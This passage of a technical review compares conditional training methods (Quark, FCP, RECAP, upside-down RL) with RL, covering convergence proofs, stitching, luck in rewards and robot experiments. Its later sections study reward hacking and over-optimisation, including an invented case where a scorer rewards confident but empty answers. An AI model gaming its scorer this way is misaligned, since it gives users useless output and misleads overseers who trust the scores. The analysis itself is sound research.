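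Here CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and both the CV and the correlation are calculated over responses sampled from the behaviour policy. Faithful labels mark a response as a success with probability equal to its score, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a cut-off doubled the CV of the success rates, and those rates had a correlation of 0.8 with the scores, the gain would be 1.6 times the gain from faithful labels. A negative correlation would make the average score fall.

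Shared parameters affect all three results. The exact versions assume each label has its own model, but in Quark one network learns all five labels. Training on a toxic response under the worst label can make toxic text slightly more likely under the best label, or it can sharpen the contrast between the two labels. The formulas don't determine which effect is stronger.

The KL penalty continually pulls the model towards the original. If we treat each A/B/C response as a single token and use Quark's coefficient of 0.05, repeated exact rounds level off at a success rate of 0.952 instead of approaching 1. Because the penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formulas above, it becomes infinite if the new model rules out any token that the original allowed, which can happen with perfect selection of the best fifth. Russo notes that TRPO, the method from which PPO developed,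 limits divergence in the same direction as this penalty. Its policies have to keep some probability on the old choices, while success conditioning can drop them.

### Do repeated rounds converge?

Russo analyzed a single round and left open whether repeated rounds converge. Brun and Sun prove that they do for a broad class of decision problems, including tasks with many steps and random outcomes. If the updates are exact, the policy's value approaches that of the best policy limited to actions the initial policy sometimes took.

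For a single choice, they also limit how many rounds this takes. Let $D$ be the initial probability of the best responses and $E$ the best success rate divided by the second best. The success rate comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after at most

$$\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}$$

rounds, rounded up. In the A/B/C example, $D$ is 0.001 and $E$ is 2, so the bound is 15 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The loop actually gets there in 10. If C started out a thousand times rarer, it would need only 10 more. Only exact updates make rarity this cheap, because a real loop would first have to find C.

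The loop improves more slowly when actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, one round closed 1% of the gap to the better action. Closing 90% of the gap takes 148 exact rounds.

For tasks with many steps, where later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, Brun and Sun prove that a number of rounds proportional to $(1/\varepsilon)^p$ is enough. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best first action from the worst starting point is worth half the maximum, their formula gives a $p$ of about 98. An exponent that large makes the guarantee useless in practice, although Brun and Sun note that the loop may converge much faster on typical problems. Value iteration and policy iteration, two standard methods that calculate how good each action is, need a number of rounds proportional only to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

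Brun and Sun see some benefit in how slowly success conditioning changes the policy. It keeps some probability on every action that the initial policy used, so with enough samples researchers can keep measuring how well each action works. But Brun and Sun's proofs assume that the success rates are known exactly. Russo warns that with finite samples, nothing forces the model to keep exploring, and it could settle on a poor policy.

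An earlier proof covers reward-weighted regression (RWR). Brun and Sun explain that Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues studied a version in 2022 that multiplies each action's log-likelihood by its expected reward. With exact fitting and fresh data, its update is the same as success conditioning. They proved that it converges to an optimal policy if every reward is positive and the initial policy gives every action some probability. Eventually the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but the proof doesn't limit how long it takes to reach that stage. (Upside-down RL, which trains on many different requests, needs a nearly deterministic environment for comparable guarantees.)

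The RWR experiments on fixed data used exponential weights, $\exp(R/\beta)$, instead. If each response has a fixed score and every round uses fresh data, $k$ exact rounds with these weights give a policy proportional to $p_0(y)\exp(kR(y)/\beta)$. This is the solution to KL-regularised RL on the reward $R$ with coefficient $\beta/k$. Repeated RWR with these weights is closer to standard RLHF than success conditioning is, because it uses the reward itself rather than the logarithm of a success rate.

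### Getting the effect of more rounds without new data

A model can sometimes produce the same distribution as several rounds of conditioning after only one round of training. The method comes from image generation, where it is known as classifier-free guidance. The model learns to generate with and without a label, and at test time we exaggerate the difference between the two. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply this to policies that control simulated robots. For a single choice with label $r$, guidance of strength $w$ gives

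$$p_w(y) \propto p(y)\left[\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}\right]^w \propto p(y)\,P(r\mid y)^w.$$

If $r$ means success, this is the formula for $k$ exact rounds with $w$ in place of $k$. A strength of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. In the A/B/C example, a strength of 10 would reach a success rate of 0.96 with no further sampling.

Frans and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, any strength of zero or more gives a policy at least as good as the original. They also point out that KL-regularised RL has solutions of the same form, in which a higher strength corresponds to a weaker penalty. Researchers can try several strengths on one trained network, whereas most RL methods require retraining for each penalty setting.

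To test guidance without learning a value function, Frans and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded actions, given the state the robot later reached. They compared ordinary conditioning with a guidance strength of 3 on 24 navigation and manipulation tasks. Guidance had a higher average success rate on 17 tasks, a lower one on 3 and the same on 4. Many differences were within the variation between runs, but some were large, such as the increases from 4% to 30% in one giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube-moving task with camera images as input.

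In another experiment, the label recorded only whether an action was at least as good as average, according to a learned value function. When a yes-or-no label depends only on the action, $P(r\mid y)$ is 0 or 1, so guidance strength should make no difference. Frans and colleagues found that changing it could still improve performance, most likely because real networks separate good actions from bad ones less sharply than the ideal model does, and guidance partly corrects this. Later rounds of sampling may provide a similar correction in language models when a verifier is fully consistent.

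However, guidance adds no new evidence and magnifies errors. If the trained model underestimates by a factor of 2 how much success favours C, a guidance strength of 10 makes C about 1,000 times too rare relative to the other responses. A new round of sampling would score the model's actual responses and could correct the mistake once C appeared.

Guidance also only partly matches repeated rounds in tasks with many steps. Each new round accounts for improvements in the policy's later actions, while guidance raises the original estimate to a power. Guiding text one token at a time has a similar limitation, because each token's chance of success assumes that the original model writes the rest. Frans and colleagues tested their method only in simulation and don't present it as a replacement for full RL.

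### Lowering the probability of bad responses

In the REINFORCE identity above, a response that misses the top bin has a weight of zero. Most on-policy RL methods instead subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, which gives bad responses a negative weight. For a group in which a fraction $q$ of the responses is correct, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, write GRPO's advantages as

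$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38 and the single wrong response gets −2.65. In both cases, the wrong responses account for half of the total absolute weight. In reward conditioning, the probability of wrong responses under the high label falls only because probabilities must sum to 1 or shared parameters happen to lower it.

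As in the RC-GRPO calculation, the baseline's contribution averages to zero, so it mainly reduces noise. For a yes-or-no reward with success rate $\rho$, the mean squared weight on a response is $\rho$ without a baseline and $\rho(1-\rho)$ with the average reward as the baseline. This is a tenfold reduction at a success rate of 90% but makes almost no difference at 1%. Negative updates should therefore reduce noise most on problems that the model usually solves. Quark has no baseline, and Lu and colleagues describe sorting responses into quantiles as their alternative way to handle variation in the rewards.

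Negative updates have another advantage when samples are finite. If the model can adjust each response separately, raising the probability of one sampled success makes every other response less likely, including good ones that it didn't sample. Lowering the probability of a sampled failure instead raises the probability of all the alternatives. In the A/B/C example, lowering A's probability after it fails would make both B and C more likely, even if neither had appeared in the batch.

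Real language models can't adjust each response separately, so penalising a wrong answer can also make correct answers less likely. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, but GRPO gives the same negative advantage to every token in it. In Deng and colleagues' simplified model of training, a penalised token lowers the probability of a correct answer more when the network's internal state and prediction error at that token are both similar to those at a token in the correct answer. They use this result to estimate whether each token makes the group's correct answers more or less likely.

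Most tokens had little effect, and training only on the most influential ones worked about as well as full GRPO on mathematics problems. Giving more weight to tokens that made the correct answers more likely improved accuracy when the model gave its single most likely answer, while favoring tokens that made those answers less likely improved pass@k by leaving more probability for other solutions. So negative updates can help preserve variety, but their effect depends on which tokens they apply to. Deng and colleagues changed the weights of positive and negative updates together, so their results don't measure how much GRPO gains from negative updates overall.

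Quark's repetition experiment gives more direct evidence. Adding the unlikelihood loss nearly doubled Quark's diversity score, and the reward rose faster during training, but accuracy at predicting the next token of real Wikipedia text fell from 41.6% to 39.4%. Penalizing whole responses for wrong final answers is likely to be less efficient, because the step that caused the error can't be identified from the answer alone, whereas a repeated token is easy to identify as the cause of repetition.

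Other comparisons suggest that a conditional method can sometimes work well without negative updates. FCP matched GRPO on mathematics, and raters judged Quark and PPO equally good at avoiding toxic text on the main test. Neither comparison isolates the effect of negative updates, because the methods also differ in their labels, schedules and KL penalties. Researchers could test this more directly by running GRPO with and without its negative advantages set to zero, on the same model and prompts.

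On-policy RL also lets researchers set the strength of the KL penalty directly, while in repeated exact conditioning it depends on the number of rounds. On-policy RL can use the size of each reward, whereas Quark treats two responses in the same quantile as equally good even if one scored much higher.

### Putting scored responses in the prompt

Scored responses can also steer a model without any training. In score-conditioned prompting, the prompt contains several earlier responses to the same input, each with its score, and an instruction to write one that scores higher. These scores describe the responses already in the prompt, whereas a reward token describes the response to come. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) compare the effect of such a prompt with that of a REINFORCE update on the same responses.

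Their argument concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. They construct a simplified attention layer that adds

$$\Delta h = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (r_i-\bar r)\,y_i$$

to the model's internal state. Here $y_i$ is a vector representing response $i$, $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ is the average score and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This equals the REINFORCE update to the internal state if the output layer compares that state directly with the response vectors. Without centred scores, or with a general output layer, the match is only an analogy. The proof establishes that attention can carry out such an update, but not that trained models do so in this way.

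Centring the scores makes the layer push away from below-average responses. The experiments didn't meet this condition because their prompts used raw scores. Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a version with softmax attention, the kind that most language models use. Its weights are always positive, so a low-scoring example has less influence but never a negative one. Like Quark, this version lacks the direct penalty that GRPO applies to bad responses.

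In their main experiments, Kaneko and Baldwin gave each model prompts containing eight of its own responses. They measured how much the prompt changed the probability of each response and compared this change with the response's score. Across five open models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.49 to 0.71 on DROP, a reading test. Shuffling the scores brought the correlations close to zero, so the models were responding to the scores and not just to the quality of the text.

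They then made one REINFORCE update on the same eight responses and compared the two patterns of probability changes. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.45 for every model and task. A similarity of 0.45 is an angle of about 63 degrees, so the two patterns have the same general direction but differ a great deal in detail. Any method that favours high-scoring responses would show some similarity to REINFORCE, so this is weak evidence that the model is performing a policy-gradient update internally.

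Kaneko and Baldwin also repeated the procedure for ten rounds, scoring new responses and adding them to the next prompt. Scores rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Their theory bounds how far one simplified update can move the model's output distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that scores will keep rising or bound the total change over many rounds. Because the weights never change, the model loses its gains when the scored examples leave the prompt.

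## Does the answer change for tasks with many steps?

The answer changes in two ways for tasks with many steps, such as conversations, tool use and robot control. First, a model trained with return labels on a fixed dataset can fail to learn a good course of action even when every part of it is in the data. New rounds of data collection therefore matter more, because the model can combine those parts in a new attempt. Second, luck distorts the labels more, because the environment affects the score. Labelling each step by its advantage helps with both problems, and robots trained this way have improved over repeated rounds, but some lucky actions still get good labels.

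### What the environment adds

When a language model answers in one turn, it writes every token after the prompt. In a longer task, the environment also affects what happens next, as when a user replies, a search tool returns results, or a cardboard sheet sticks to the one below it. The same action can lead to different next states, and the final score depends partly on events outside the model's control.

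The guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved weakens quickly as the number of steps increases, because the shortfall it allows grows with the square of that number. For a 20-step task with 1% randomness at each step and return coverage of 20%, the bound allows a shortfall of 28 points, which is more than the highest possible total of 20.

Return coverage tends to fall too. If the behaviour policy makes each decision correctly 80% of the time, it gets every decision right in 11% of ten-step episodes, but in only about one in 70,000 fifty-step episodes.

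### Joining parts of different attempts

Suppose an assistant has to open the right file and then fix a bug in it. It scores 1 if the bug is fixed and 0 otherwise. Its developers have two sets of logs:

- In 200 episodes, the assistant starts from a user's description of the problem. It opens the right file half the time, and then always makes the wrong edit.
- In 100 episodes, the right file is already open, and the assistant always makes the correct edit.

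Anyone reading both sets could combine them into the solution, which is to open the right file and then make the correct edit. Researchers call this stitching. Return conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. No episode that starts from a description scores 1, so the data don't define what the model should do there when asked for a 1. When asked for a 0, the model opens the right file half the time and then makes the wrong edit. The user could ask for a 0 at first and switch to 1 once the file is open, but that would still work only half the time, and the user would have to know when to switch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse an environment with this structure and show that standard conditioning never earns reward from the difficult starting point.

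A network might still find the solution by generalising, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which a simulated point had to get round a wall to a goal. The data contained trips from the start to the upper part of the map and trips from the left side to the goal. RvS, which receives only the current position and the target return, did almost as well as methods designed to stitch, but it seems to have followed the most common behaviour until it reached familiar positions. After the researchers added trips that left the start in the wrong direction, RvS did no better than imitating the top-scoring episodes.

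The Decision Transformer failed even on the easier dataset. It reads the whole history, and every recorded trip from the start had continued to the top of the map. Language models also read the whole history, so they could have the same difficulty. But a pretrained model may recognise that an open file needs the same edit however it was opened.

Dynamic programming can stitch because it works out each state's value from the values of the states that follow. Once it has learned that an open file can lead to a score of 1, it can give credit for opening the file. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that these methods did far better than conditioning in simulated mazes when the data came from a very random policy. Conditioning did better than some of them on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations. The simpler dynamic-programming method was unstable with so little data but recovered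 with 5,000 expert episodes.

A new round of sampling can also do the stitching. Suppose the model, given a user's description and a target score of 1, happens to open the right file half the time, then recognises the situation and makes the correct edit. Half the new episodes are then complete successes with a score of 1, and the model can learn from them in the next round. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, the first dataset already contained many complete good responses.

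### When high totals are exponentially rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate an obstacle other than stitching with another deterministic environment, where the best course of action is within the data's range but almost never appears in full.

An agent first chooses between two paths. The fast path pays 1 for each correct action and the slow path pays 0.5, and a wrong action ends the payments. The behaviour policy chooses each path half the time. It acts correctly 10% of the time on the fast path and 50% of the time on the slow one. A total of $k$ takes $k$ correct actions on the fast path and $2k$ on the slow path, so

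$$P(k \mid \text{fast}) \propto 0.1^k, \qquad P(k \mid \text{slow}) \propto 0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k.$$

A model asked for a total of 5 would therefore choose the slow path about 98 times as often as the fast one. It would favour the fast path only when asked for a total above half the number of steps $H$, which the slow path can't reach. These totals have a probability of at most about $10^{-H/2}$, so a 20-step task would need around ten billion episodes. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each step.

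Repeating the loop doesn't automatically solve this. The best total among the first 1,000 episodes would probably be around 4 and come from the slow path, so a loop that conditions on the best total so far would then collect mostly slow-path episodes.

The same problem appeared when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained neural networks on random walks across a plane. Each step in the goal region earned a reward of 1, but each step in a larger ring around it earned −1, so a walk that crossed the goal usually ended with a negative total. The conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total. When the reward instead rose smoothly as the walk approached the goal, the models did well, though not as well as the best dynamic-programming method. A score for partial progress could help a language agent for the same reason.

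### Repeating the loop when outcomes are random

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies upside-down RL over many rounds, where the Decision Transformer uses only one. A command can name a state to reach instead of a return, and after every round the agent trains on pieces of its episodes, each labelled with the goal it reached. The proofs cover finite environments and assume unlimited data and exact training.

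Repeated rounds converge to optimal behaviour if the environment is deterministic, and behaviour stays close to optimal if the environment is nearly deterministic. For the limit of infinitely many rounds, Štrupl and colleagues prove this in two special cases. One requires the starting distribution to include certain states and commands, and the other requires the nearby deterministic environment to have only one optimal policy. Mixing a little random action into every new policy removes the need for either condition.

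There is no such guarantee in a more random environment. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate change abruptly. An agent tested against a simulated user could therefore have a different success rate with a slightly different user, even with unlimited training data.

The instability comes from relabelling, in which an agent that tries for one goal and reaches another by accident then trains on the episode as an example of how to reach the second. Štrupl and colleagues show that if the loop instead keeps only the pieces of episodes in which the agent did what it was commanded to do, the update becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges to an optimal policy even when outcomes are random. However, the loop then learns from far fewer examples.

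A pass-or-fail task can turn into this safe case by itself. If the loop always requests success and favours successful episodes for training, its data eventually consist of successes that followed a request for success. But favouring high returns can backfire if the highest returns are rare and attempts to reach them often end badly, because the agent may neglect a moderate return that it could get reliably.

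Repeated rounds can correct for luck only if a good action earns the requested reward more reliably than the alternatives do. In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, one ideal round of conditioning on a reward of 1 gave an average reward of −0.17, because the model still sometimes chose a gamble that yields 1 only half the time and loses on average. If the loop repeats with the same request and fresh data, the odds of choosing the safe action over the gamble double every round, so the average rises to 0.30 after two rounds, 0.61 after three and 0.89 after five. But if a gamble occasionally yielded more than 1 and the user asked for that amount, the safe action would disappear in the first round and never return.

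Online data collection also requires the agent to vary its behaviour. The original Decision Transformer always chose the same action for the same input, so in a deterministic environment it would keep collecting the same episode. The Online Decision Transformer (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) instead samples its actions from a probability distribution. As Štrupl and colleagues explain, it trains by maximum likelihood and adds a term that rewards varied choices. These changes make online fine-tuning possible, but the model still conditions on raw returns, so it is subject to the same instability in random environments.

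### RECAP: conditioning robots on advantage

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied repeated conditional training to much longer tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method, RECAP, in $\pi^*_{0.6}$: *a VLA That Learns From Experience*. A VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. They ran at 50 movement commands per second, so an attempt could involve 10,000 to 30,000 commands.

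After training on demonstrations, RECAP repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts an operator can take over to correct a mistake. The new data join everything collected earlier.
2. A value function learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
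3. The policy trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in the input before each action.

The reward is −1 for every step, and the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted future reward given what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. Then the advantage is $-50 - 200 + 300 = 50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. Actions from human corrections always get the positive label. In use, the robot always receives "Advantage: positive".

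A return label would describe the whole attempt, but RECAP can label a good grasp positive even if the robot later drops the box. The policy sometimes trains without the label, so it can use the guidance method from Frans and colleagues. Amin and colleagues preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label, because strong guidance can produce aggressive movements.

They tracked two tasks over two rounds. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

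| Task | New attempts per round | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without human corrections | Success rate above 90%, throughput higher | Throughput 50% above the start |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Success rate higher, throughput lower | Throughput twice the initial level |

In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round even though the success rate rose, which suggests that the robot worked more slowly. After one round, the method might have seemed to do little for this task. With laundry, the second round mainly increased speed. On two harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the model trained on demonstrations.

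RECAP could also remove a specific mistake. The model trained on demonstrations often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot met a strict folding standard in 97% of attempts.

These experiments don't separate the value of fresh data from the value of more data, because Amin and colleagues did not train on the same number of extra attempts from the initial policy for comparison. Human corrections also added actions that the robot might never have tried, so the laundry experiments without corrections are the best evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts.

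On the simpler laundry task, RECAP had much higher throughput than PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to actions with higher advantages. All three methods used the same stored data, so the comparison is a fair test of how well they reuse old data. But PPO is designed for fresh samples and needed very small updates to remain stable. We can't infer from this result how RECAP compares with PPO when PPO can collect its own data.

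### Does the advantage label repair the luck problem?

The answer changes for tasks with many steps if the advantage is an average over an action's possible outcomes. RECAP instead calculates the advantage from the one outcome that occurred, and replaces only the later part of the episode with a prediction.

In the earlier example, a good action succeeds 90% of the time, a bad one succeeds 10% of the time, and the behaviour policy has an average success rate of 0.18. The expected advantage is $0.9 - 0.18 = 0.72$ for the good action and $0.1 - 0.18 = -0.08$ for the bad one. With a threshold of zero, a model trained on these labels would always choose the good action and succeed 90% of the time.

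With a single outcome, every success has an advantage of 0.82 and every failure −0.18, whichever action came first. The labels are then identical to pass-or-fail labels, so the model succeeds only 50% of the time, as it did with ordinary success conditioning.

RECAP's window of $N$ steps determines how much luck affects the label. Subtracting $V(o_t)$ removes the effect of an easy or difficult starting position. The label accounts for what happens after the window only through $V(o_{t+N})$, which predicts an average over similar situations. Chance events within the window still affect the label, so a careless grasp may get a positive label if it happens to hold and the robot quickly moves on.

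A shorter window removes more luck from the label but makes it depend more on the accuracy of the value function. If $V$ is too optimistic about some arrangement of the cardboard, every action that leads to it looks good. Amin and colleagues estimate $V$ by fitting the returns that followed each observation. They acknowledge that more sophisticated estimates could be better, but found this one simple and reliable.

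The window also determines whether a model can learn to stitch from advantage labels. In the file-editing example, half the episodes with the right file open end in success, so having it open has a value of 0.5. No episode that starts from a description succeeds, so the start has a value of 0. With a one-step window, opening the right file has an advantage of 0.5, the correct edit 0.5 and the wrong edit −0.5. A model trained on these labels would do both steps correctly, without any new data. If the window covers the whole episode, opening the file has an advantage of 0 and the model can't learn to stitch. The one-step result assumes that the value function depends only on the current state. If it took the full history as input, it could learn that episodes starting from a description had always failed, and give the open file a value of 0 in those episodes.

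Advantage labels could also reduce the exponential scaling in the two-path example, but they would need more than one round. Under the original behaviour policy, the slow path earns 0.5 on average and the fast path only 0.11, because the policy makes so many mistakes there. The first round would therefore favour the slow path, but it would also teach the model the correct action on each path, since that action has a positive advantage. If the agent still tried the fast path occasionally in the next round, it would earn much more there, and the labels would switch to favour that path. This requires the agent to keep exploring, and Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy, relying on randomness in the policy and on human corrections.

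Amin and colleagues' experiments don't vary the amount of luck, so they can't show how much of the problem RECAP solves in practice. Researchers can deal with luck more directly when they train software agents. If a simulator can save its state, they can restart from the same point several times, try the same action and average the results. This is harder with a physical robot, which can't easily return a crumpled shirt to exactly the same position.

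### What later robot experiments found

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares its own method with an adapted version of RECAP on five tasks, including stool assembly and packing a phone into its box, with 120 test trials per task. All the methods started from a shared policy that succeeded 81.0% of the time on average. One round of the adapted RECAP raised this to about 86%, while the paper's own method reached 97.3%. On phone packing, RECAP scored 75.0%, slightly below the starting policy's 79.2%, but a difference of five successes in 120 trials could easily be chance.

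The winning method imitates only successful attempts, without a reward token, and trains more often on the parts that resemble situations in which the robot recently failed. Up to 96 robots kept collecting data during training and received updated policies. RECAP had only one offline round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of label from the effect of refreshing the data more often. Amin and colleagues' box-assembly result shows that a single round can be a poor predictor of RECAP's eventual performance. RECAP did have the advantage of also training on human corrections.

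Another test in the paper shows that collecting fresh successes isn't enough. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7% on phone packing. When it sampled all successful attempts equally, it reached only 64.2%, which was worse than the starting policy. More frequent policy updates, which keep the data fresher, didn't always help either. Sending new policies to the robots every 500 training steps led to 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 steps and 75.0% for every 100. Very frequent updates may leave too little time to gather experience with each version.

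Other groups have changed when RECAP collects data or which data it uses. *SOP* (2026) runs RECAP in a continuous online system that publishes new model weights every 25 training steps. *WCM* (2026) replaces the value function and reports real-robot results after eight rounds of updates. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains the value function on successful and failed attempts but the policy only on successful ones, which combines advantage labels with filtering.

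*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo et al., 2026) labels actions by progress towards success instead of by advantage. Actions in successful attempts and effective corrections get a label of 1, and actions that led to a mistake before a correction get 0. In attempts that fail completely, early actions can keep a fairly high label, but the label drops to an eighth of its initial value by the halfway point. On tasks where the researchers deliberately introduced errors, average success rose from 20% to 75%. Luck still affects these labels, since a poor action gets a 1 if the attempt succeeds anyway.

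Too little exploration may limit how much later rounds can add. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulated robot's attempts became more alike during GRPO training. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them. Kong and colleagues therefore added tokens that request different styles of behaviour, such as straightening a shirt before folding it. RC-GRPO's random tokens instead request good or bad results.

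On four real tasks, adding the style tokens to an existing method of repeated offline training raised average success by 6.25 percentage points. With 20 test attempts per task, that is five more successes in 80 attempts. In the more thorough simulation tests, the tokens helped most on the longest tasks, raising success from 95.2% to 97.8%.

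## What goes wrong over many rounds?

Repeated rounds amplify whatever the scorer rewards, including its mistakes. In the clearest case from conditional training, requests for concise answers made FCP's responses shorter and shorter. Some alignment researchers have argued that conditioning is safer than RL because it keeps the model close to a known distribution. This argument is fairly strong for one round with a moderate request, but every further round weakens the guarantee that the model stays close.

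### How a scoring error grows

In an online run, the scores from one round determine which responses the next round makes more likely. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) is a post about the online form of the Decision Transformer. In a reply to it, Korbak pointed out that a model trained on its own samples without any outside reward should not change on average. For single-turn text, the scores alone therefore determine the direction in which the model changes, so a mistaken score moves the model as effectively as a correct one.

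In an invented example, a scorer approves ordinary answers 30% of the time and good answers 60% of the time, and both rates match how often the answers are useful. It also approves confident but empty answers 90% of the time, although they are never useful. The starting model writes 90% ordinary, 9.9% good and 0.1% empty answers. Exact rounds of success conditioning then have these effects:

| Rounds | Empty answers | Approved by the scorer | Actually useful |
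|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 45% | 43% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 59% | 51% |
| 10 | 37% | 71% | 38% |
| 15 | 82% | 84% | 11% |

The approval rate rises in every round, but usefulness peaks after six rounds, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation. Both rise at first, and someone who watched only the approval rate would see no reason to stop. A single offline round would have raised the share of empty answers to only 0.3%.

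Something similar happened in the experiments by Ramnath and colleagues, where a reward for factual correctness led T5 to repeat safe statements.

### Shrinking answers in FCP

Some of the favourable reviews that FCP receives as requests praise brevity. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* reports that when these reviews were included, the average response got shorter over a run of about 70 steps and the training loss became unstable. After Luo and colleagues removed every request related to length, responses grew steadily longer instead, as they often do when GRPO trains a model to reason.

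Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. A request for a concise answer produces a short one, the reviewer confirms that it is concise, and training makes short answers more likely under that request. The next round starts from shorter answers and repeats the process.

This can happen even without an outright mistake by the reviewer, because "concise" doesn't specify a length. Suppose response lengths follow a normal distribution with an average of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, and the chance of praise for brevity halves with every extra 300 tokens. Each exact round would then cut the average by about 52 tokens, and the reviews would include no length at which to stop. On mathematics problems, this shortening conflicts with accuracy, since a model often needs a long chain of reasoning to reach the right answer.

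Removing the requests was enough to stop the collapse, even though GPT-5-nano could still praise brevity when it reviewed the new answers. This suggests that the collapse came from the combination of asking for short answers and then training on them. Length may be unusually easy to spot, though, because researchers can plot it and search the reviews for words such as "concise". A preference for a confident tone could grow in the same way without showing up in any standard measurement.

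### Do FCP's lower scores mean less reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues argue that FCP is less prone than GRPO to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The scores GPT-5-nano gave both methods rose sharply at first. Later, FCP's scores fell behind GRPO's, but its accuracy stayed about as high as GRPO's. They conclude that GRPO was over-optimising the score, whereas FCP never trains directly to increase it.

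That could be right, but at least three other explanations fit the same curves:

- **Better writing.** GPT-5-nano scores overall quality, while the tests check only final answers. GRPO may have made correct solutions clearer, which would be a real improvement.
- **Longer answers.** GPT-5-nano's published examples of fully positive reviews all praise brevity. FCP's responses grew longer once the length-related requests were gone, which could have cost it points.
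- **Different problems.** The scores come from answers to training problems, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests. GRPO may simply have solved more of the training problems.

GPT-5-nano also had the correct answer in its prompt, which should have made it hard for either model to get a wrong answer marked as right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take correct answers from both models to the same problems and have human raters, or an unrelated judge, compare how well they are written. If GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher but the other judges did not, the reward-hacking explanation would look much stronger.

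### Over-optimisation in iterated RLHF

The most systematic evidence on repeated rounds comes from PPO. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" reward throughout. Each of their four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better answer in each pair.
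2. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, learned from those choices.
3. PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps to increase the small model's score.

In the first round, the true reward eventually collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, because the small reward model had learned from answers like those it was now scoring. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimised to some extent. Average scores did not show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores from the two reward models, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

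We can't apply these results directly to Quark or FCP, which keep the same scorer from start to finish. Their later rounds are more like a longer first round in this experiment. But they probably optimize against the scorer much less strongly. In the ideal case worked out earlier, 16 rounds of Quark select the best 1 in 4,845 of the original responses, a divergence of only 8.5, and 16 rounds on fresh data alone would reach 26. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and a small reward model that was probably easy to exploit. The comparison is rough, because a real network can drift further than the ideal one, and some of PPO's divergence may come from changes that don't affect the reward.

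### Why conditioning might be safer

Marks illustrates the idea by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of fur and whiskers. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces a normal picture, because it stays close to its training images. Likewise, an agent trained on human behaviour and conditioned on a high reward should act like a person who does the task well. If nobody in the data knocked over vases, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if the reward function doesn't mention vases.

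Steiner (2022), in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, makes a similar argument for language models. RLHF looks for the highest available score, even if the way to get it is to exploit the raters' biases. A request for a score that people regularly achieve should produce less exploitative text, and more varied text too. (Steiner calls the title hyperbolic and accepts that conditioning is a harder learning problem, which tends to cost performance.)

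A simple bound makes the argument precise. A quantiliser is a system that picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of what some base distribution $\mu$ would do. It can't make any response more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

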